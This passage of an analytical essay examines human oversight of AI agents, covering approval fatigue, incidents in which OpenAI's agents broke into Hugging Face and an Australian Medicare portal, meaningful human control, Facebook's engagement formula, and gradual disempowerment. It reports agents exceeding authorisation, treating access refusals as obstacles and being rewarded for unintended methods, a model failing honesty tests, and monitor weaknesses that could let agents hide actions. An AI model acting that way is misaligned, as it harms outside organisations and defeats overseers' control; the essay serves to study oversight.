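This reaches 50% after 69 mistakes and 99% after about 460. So she can discover a recurring error in time to correct it if the company can tolerate the first few hundred mistakes. That may be acceptable if the agents are mislabelling invoices, but not if they are deleting customers' records.

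### How people supervise agents now

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which describes how users supervised Claude Code, the company's AI agent for writing and running software, in late 2025 and early 2026. Users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

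Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply technical information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). A user who interrupts for these reasons is paying attention to the work but might not spot a dangerous command.

Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that 73% had a human involved in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. In the company with 50 agents, 0.8% would be 40 actions an hour, which one reviewer could check before they took effect if they could be reliably identified. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see any supervision by its customers that was missing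 from its records.

By August 2026 Anthropic had concluded that individual approvals had little effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, although they rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic funded an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, in which researchers replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command partway through a coding session. The researchers then tested the same commands on a separate program that automatically blocks actions it classifies as risky.

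| | Tester approved | Tester blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 800 | 137 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 110 | 6 | 116 |
| Total | 910 | 143 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the automated check stopped 89%. Using both would have raised the total only to 89.6%, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. Testers blocked about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

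Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. The testers worked in an artificial environment where deleting a file would not affect them, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own projects. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them. Anthropic made the automated check the default for many users in August, but still advised people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

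There is little independent evidence on this question. *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, written by a network-equipment executive for TechRadar, cites research in which 57% of IT leaders expected to remove humans from the loop within a year. The article does not name the survey, and the executive's company sells products in this market. Amazon, by contrast, has reportedly begun requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. Neither article shows how many errors human reviewers catch.

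### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their ability to find security weaknesses, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over six days, and that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person who spent one minute on each, working 40 hours a week, would need 29 weeks to read them all.

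Hugging Face noticed first, and announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it. The software developer Simon Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day without realising that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI realised this on 20 July, when it tried to help Hugging Face cancel stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. The agents carried no identifier like the one that lets a stock exchange tell which broker sent an order.

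Only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves. It had this decision authority throughout, and its staff had a chance to use it before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted them to suspicious activity on 27 June, 23 days before OpenAI understood what the agents had done. The on-call staff traced the activity to agents in an evaluation and decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Another team had seen some of the same behaviour a month earlier. The agents worked too fast for anyone to read everything they wrote, but the 27 June warning arrived in time, and staff made an ordinary human judgement about it.

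OpenAI published an account on 26 August and acknowledged that early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, which excludes the decision of 27 June. A company that sets the limits of an inquiry into itself is only partly accountable. Prosecutors can ask wider questions, and by late August Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and other states had told it to preserve documents.

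OpenAI has since adopted a rule that resembles a trading limit. CyberScoop reports that staff must receive an alert within 30 minutes after a problem is detected, and that the work pauses automatically if nobody resolves it. The agents no longer keep running by default when an employee is mistaken or absent, unless the employee wrongly marks the problem as resolved. The 50 agents in the invented company could still take 2,500 actions in those 30 minutes, so the rule limits long failures better than sudden ones.

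### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website a month before the Hugging Face attack. The agent was researching medical spending during an internal test when it obtained non-public data from a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The data included aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the government rated the impact as low.

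The delays are more serious than the damage. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs them from documents released to the Australian parliament:

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
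| 11 September | Government staff read the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to search the records of billions of earlier runs. Nobody at Medicare could have stopped the agent, since nobody there knew about it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

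Kwon answered for OpenAI at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised and said the company had wanted to establish more of the facts before telling anyone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. The committee could question Kwon and criticise the company in public, which is a limited form of accountability. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the government also set up a task force to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime.

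OpenAI now monitors training runs as they happen. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that this allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. The original delay was 83 days, and the improvement suggests that much of it was avoidable. But OpenAI still decides what to monitor and which incidents count. Kwon supported mandatory reporting, which the Australian government was considering. A legal duty would make it easier to punish a company that stays silent, though a regulator would still need some way to learn about unreported incidents.

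### Meaningful human control

People who cannot review every action need another way to control the system. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons. Many people agreed that humans should keep "meaningful" control over these weapons but disagreed about what this required. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in every attack but does not really control any of them.

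Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of free action by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that she has made her own. Someone who stays at home because it is raining, and would go out if it stopped, has a kind of control that someone with a compulsion to stay indoors lacks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from one person to a whole arrangement of people, software and institutions.

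In the routing case, the parcel company failed both of their conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means the arrangement's behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons, or the facts bearing on them, changed. Tracing means at least one person involved understands the system and accepts responsibility for what it does.

Neither condition requires someone to approve each action, so a fast system can still be under meaningful human control. An official's approval of every action doesn't guarantee such control, even when the system is slow.

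In share trading, a limit on orders is a simple form of tracking. A firm has a reason not to risk more than it can afford, and the software stops trading when another order would exceed that amount. Knight's router failed the tracking condition. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, which was a decisive reason to stop, but the information never reached the router.

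Rule 15c3-5 also makes tracing a legal requirement by requiring a certificate from the chief executive. The certificate only works if it reflects some understanding of the system. Knight's chief executive had signed one, but nobody at the firm had considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The engineers who tried to repair it made things worse because they did not understand it well enough. The SEC could immediately identify a responsible firm, without finding anyone who had been in control of the router.

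OpenAI's agents also failed to track the relevant reasons, the strongest of which belonged to people outside the company. Hugging Face did not want anyone breaking into its systems, and the Medicare portal refused the agent's requests for certain data. People had decided who could see that data, but the agent treated the refusals as obstacles. Training may have contributed, since Axios reports that OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents for completing tasks by methods it had not intended. The agents were responding to a score that captured only part of what OpenAI wanted and even less of what Hugging Face wanted.

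Tracing is harder to judge. Kwon could explain in October why OpenAI had taken so long to report the Medicare breach, but tracing requires that someone in June understood what the agent might do and was prepared to answer for it. In the Hugging Face case, people on call looked at the agents' behaviour and made a decision. They may have had the authority that tracing requires but not the understanding.

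### Checking whether the conditions hold

The main objection to this account is that outsiders, and often developers, would struggle to tell whether a system meets either condition. Tracking depends on what a system would do in circumstances that may never have occurred. Testers can change the circumstances and watch how the system responds, much as Kenton and colleagues do in their test for agency, but only for cases they think of.

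Suppose testers give an agent 3,000 situations in which it has a good reason to stop, and it stops every time. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 such situations. If the 50 agents together took 5,000 actions an hour and every action involved such a situation, that rate would still allow up to about five failures an hour. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, so it would be useless if the agent behaved differently during tests.

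Tracing depends on what a person understands, which is also hard to inspect. A company can always name someone, and that person can sign a statement in good faith, as Knight's chief executive did. It is also unclear how much the person must understand. A strict standard would rule out every agent built on a large language model, because nobody can predict each action such a model takes, while a lenient standard would accept anyone who had read the manual. People may also disagree about whose reasons count, since a trading firm, its customers and its regulator all have reasons that bear on an order, and these sometimes conflict.

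Defenders of the account could reply that it sets a goal, and that institutions can check more modest conditions that make meeting it more likely. A regulator can send test orders that exceed a broker's limit and see whether the system blocks them. A company can stage a false alert at an unexpected time, measure how long the person on call takes to stop the agents, if she does, and ask her to explain her decision. Such a drill at Knight would have shown before August 2012 that nobody knew when to disconnect the router. A similar drill at OpenAI might have shown whether the staff on call would recognise an alert like the one they received on 27 June.

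## Can an institution overrule a system it depends on?

An institution can keep the passwords and the legal right to stop a system but lose the practical power to do so, because it can no longer manage without the system. A drill can therefore show that the employee on call knows how to stop a company's AI agents without showing whether the company would be willing to leave them off for a month.

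Suppose two hospitals use the same software to schedule operations, and each loses £200,000 for every day without a schedule (the figures are invented). The first has kept a few staff who still draw up schedules by hand. They could take over in two days, so stopping the software would cost £400,000. The second has let its schedulers go and would need six weeks to hire and train new ones, so stopping would cost 42 × £200,000, or £8.4 million. Both directors have an off switch and the right to use it, but if neither hospital can afford to lose more than £5 million, only the first can overrule the software.

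An institution may also be able to withstand the losses from overruling a system and still decide not to. Outsiders can easily mistake this choice for dependence, since the system keeps running either way. Facebook's handling of its feed after 2018 helps distinguish the two, because leaked documents show what the staff proposed and why the chief executive refused.

### Facebook's points for comments

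Metz reported for CNN Business that in late 2017 Facebook's users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. Early the next year the company gave its News Feed a new objective, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said publicly that the change would strengthen ties between friends and family, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, drew on internal documents showing that the company also made the change because staff feared users might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

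Under Facebook's internal point system, a like was worth one point, and a reaction or a reshare without text was worth five. A significant comment, a message or a fuller reshare was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on how well the people knew each other. Before that adjustment, four significant comments in an argument earned 120 points, more than 100 likes did.

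The change to Facebook's feed formula worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. But when the company's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse. Company researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new formula had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Staff also warned in internal memos that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

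Among several fixes, staff proposed removing a boost for posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. In early tests on health and civic posts, weakening this boost reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. According to her April 2020 memo, he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

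Staff argued that the measure rewarded the wrong behaviour, but Zuckerberg still used it to judge their fix. He would accept a fix only if it hardly reduced the comments and reshares that the formula had been built to produce. In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

Facebook could almost certainly have borne the cost sooner. Its revenue in 2020 was $86 billion, and in 2018 Zuckerberg had knowingly accepted a drop in the time people spent on the site. The case therefore shows an owner who had full authority to change the objective but preferred to keep it, more than a company trapped by its own software. Facebook disputes that description. Monika Bickert, its head of global policy management, said in an interview carried by Fortune (2021) that "we have not prioritized engagement over safety".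 The changes to health and civic posts partly support her claim. The documents do not show how much anger the formula added to politics, because parties had other reasons to attack each other.

Users had some influence. Facebook changed the feed because users had started to post less, and one employee said in a training video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But users could only signal that something was wrong, and Facebook decided what the problem was and how to fix it. The wider public had even less influence. Polish and Spanish voters who never used Facebook had to live with the nastier campaigns, and the parties that complained to the company also adapted to the formula.

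### What Twitter users said they wanted

An owner may reply that the feed already gives users authority, because it shows them what they choose to engage with. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this claim on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They registered their plan before running the study, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards. They used users' own judgements to compare the tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm with those in a newest-first feed.

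Compared with the newest-first feed, the algorithm amplified emotionally charged tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents. They also did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them. This last finding undermines the owner's reply, at least for politics, because people were engaging with tweets they did not especially want to see.

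Milli and colleagues considered a feed that ranks tweets by what users say they want. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it might have shown people more of the views they already held. A user's authority over her feed can therefore conflict with the public's interest in citizens hearing opposing views. A platform owner who ranked posts by survey answers instead of engagement would serve users better but would not resolve that conflict.

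The audit is a limited guide to current feeds because X has since moved to a different ranking model. A newest-first feed is also not neutral, since it favours whoever posts most often. Still, the comparison shows what the engagement formula added to the tweets people would otherwise have seen.

### Why institutions need people

Facebook listened to its users, to the extent that it did, because it needed them to keep posting. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this kind of dependence on people keeps economies, cultures and states roughly in line with what people want. They think AI could gradually remove that dependence without any system seizing power.

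The argument starts from two ways people influence institutions. They do so deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and without trying because institutions cannot run without them. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money mainly because someone needs her work. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of US national output for over a century. States need taxpayers, soldiers and people who obey most laws voluntarily, which gave even autocratic rulers a reason to pay for schools.

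Automation weakens institutions' need for people. If software does the work, people earn less, which reduces their power as customers, and a strike no longer stops production. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies' profits has less reason to ensure that its citizens have a voice.

A firm whose staff check every decision is then slower and more expensive than a competitor that lets software decide, so it loses business until it does the same or closes. People also stop training for jobs they expect software to take over, so the firm, like the hospital without schedulers, has nobody to fall back on.

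Losses of human control over the economy and the state reinforce one another. Voters could in principle use the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of their profits to influence policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich but no longer decide what the economy is for, and a worst case in which people cannot afford land, energy or food while output keeps growing. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

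The weakest step in the argument is the one from "no longer needed" to "no longer served". Pensioners in many democracies do little paid work, yet governments take care not to offend them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and that no democracy has yet had an electorate whose work it could do without. That is a fair answer, but it also means the claim has no direct historical test.

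Danaher had raised a related worry in 2016, which he called the threat of algocracy, or rule by algorithm. He was concerned that public bodies lose legitimacy when they rely on algorithms citizens cannot follow, because people lose the chance to take part in decisions that bind them, even if the decisions are good. He doubted that either resisting such systems or adapting to them would work without people giving up other things they value. His worry does not depend on competition or mass unemployment. It would apply in a prosperous country with full employment if citizens could not find out why the welfare agency refused their claims.

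### Slow adoption and open conflict

Arvind Narayanan, who told the New Mexico court how Meta could have ranked its content differently, expects AI to spread much more slowly, as does his co-author Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their joint work, Narayanan separates inventing a method from building products with it, and both from adoption. Large language models are a method, for example, and a code editor that uses one is a product. Individuals first use the editor to make simple apps, and people change how they work to suit it only later. Each stage takes time, and a model's test scores are a poor guide to whether a product based on it is useful. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think people can keep control of AI, as they have of earlier technologies, and that whether they do depends on what their institutions choose.

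Slow adoption gives institutions time to preserve alternatives to the system, for example by paying a few schedulers to stay in practice. But slow adoption alone does not answer Kulveit and colleagues, because they also describe a gradual process. A hospital that loses one scheduler a year eventually becomes as dependent as one that dismisses them all in a day, and its managers are less likely to notice. The two sides disagree about whether institutions will use the time. Narayanan and Kapoor treat control as a choice that remains open, while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make that choice too expensive.

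In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a more direct criticism. He credits Kulveit and colleagues with looking beyond the technology to the economy, culture and politics, but thinks they still treat the technology as driving everything. In their account, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He finds this lack of opposition implausible, because people who expect to lose their livelihoods usually organise. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door, with people deciding whether to walk through it.

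Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. In the same way, the expectation of powerful AI could set off a political upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

Kulveit and colleagues asked why people would not notice and stop the process, so it is a slight overstatement to say that they ignored resistance. They answered that pressure in one area spreads to the others. Jedlička makes a stronger criticism when he says that they did not explain how a backlash might succeed. He widens the range of possible futures, since a backlash could restore people's control or simply cause chaos, but he does not show which is likely.

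### The pauses of 2026

After their agents broke into other organisations' systems, the two leading AI developers stopped some of their own work, which provided a small test of these views.

| What stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release (summer) | Two weeks | In mid-August smaller runs were under way, but the largest planned run was still on hold |
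| Anthropic's outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and its riskier training (August) | Several weeks | The tests and most of the training had resumed by early September |
| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most advanced models (September) | 11 days | Work resumed on 1 October, with no internet access during training |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October) | Cancelled | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

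OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the summer pause. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A rival that skipped the monitoring could run roughly a fifth more work on the same machines. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about competition depends on differences like this one.

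*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety rules. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the company did pause, and moved about 150 product engineers to security work. *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, adds that some high-risk training was still waiting for a manual review or a better automatic check.

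OpenAI paused training in September after a configuration error gave a model in training limited internet access. Before resuming, the company had teams of its own agents try to break out. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some internet connection. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's claim that none of these weaknesses gave agents an easy way to escape without its monitors detecting them.

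METR and Redwood Research, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack, found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

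Cancelling the release was a more expensive decision, because OpenAI had a finished model to sell. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done.

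These decisions support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Both companies had strong commercial reasons to continue, but each stopped work it considered too risky. Stopping did not obviously hurt OpenAI's competitive position. By November the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

But the pauses hardly tested whether either company could withstand a long stop. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. According to its own list of releases, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, all during the second pause. It advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as capable as Astra at a fifth of the price. Customers could therefore keep using the OpenAI products they relied on, and the company continued to earn income from them. OpenAI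 showed that it could delay its next model, which is much easier than withdrawing one that other firms have built into their work.

Rivalry also shaped OpenAI's next steps. In August its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company felt great urgency to prepare for similar development elsewhere (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after cancelling its predecessor, and days before Anthropic's expected stock-market debut. OpenAI may have hurried, but the timing is equally consistent with engineers fixing a known fault, and an outsider could tell which only by seeing the test results for both models.

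OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the release, said that the company still trained its most advanced models without live internet access and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. As at Facebook, the owner has the authority to stop. OpenAI used that authority more readily than Zuckerberg did, but users and the public had no formal say in either company's decision.

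A better test would be to ask a bank, a hospital or a ministry to run for two weeks each year without its AI agents and measure what it lost. A loss that grew from year to year would be evidence of the process Kulveit and colleagues describe. If institutions kept the loss small by maintaining a fallback, Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence would look justified.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording. Each company agrees to:

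- monitor its models during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them too;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

The outside evaluator is the most useful addition. METR and Redwood found weaknesses at OpenAI that the company's own staff had missed or left unfixed, and the accord commits five other companies to a similar check. The board committee is also useful because it gives worried employees someone other than the chief executive to go to.

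However, the accord is not a law and sets no penalty for a company that breaks its word. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. The evaluators report to the company's directors, and none of the four commitments requires anyone to publish the results. The commitments also do not set a point at which a company must stop training or withdraw a model. Each company therefore decides for itself when a risk justifies a pause, and a cautious company has no assurance that its rivals will pause as well. According to the text, it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law later. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in about February 2027.

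The Facebook case suggests limits to what the accord's structure could achieve. Facebook already had an internal team that found the problem, tested a remedy and reported to the company's leadership. An independent board committee might have asked why the remedy could not reduce MSI, but directors whom a controlling shareholder can replace may not press him very hard. The accord would also not have covered the feed, because it applies only to companies' most advanced AI models. Even if it had, the formula might have passed the accord's main test, whether the technology "behaves as intended", because it produced more comments, as Facebook had intended.
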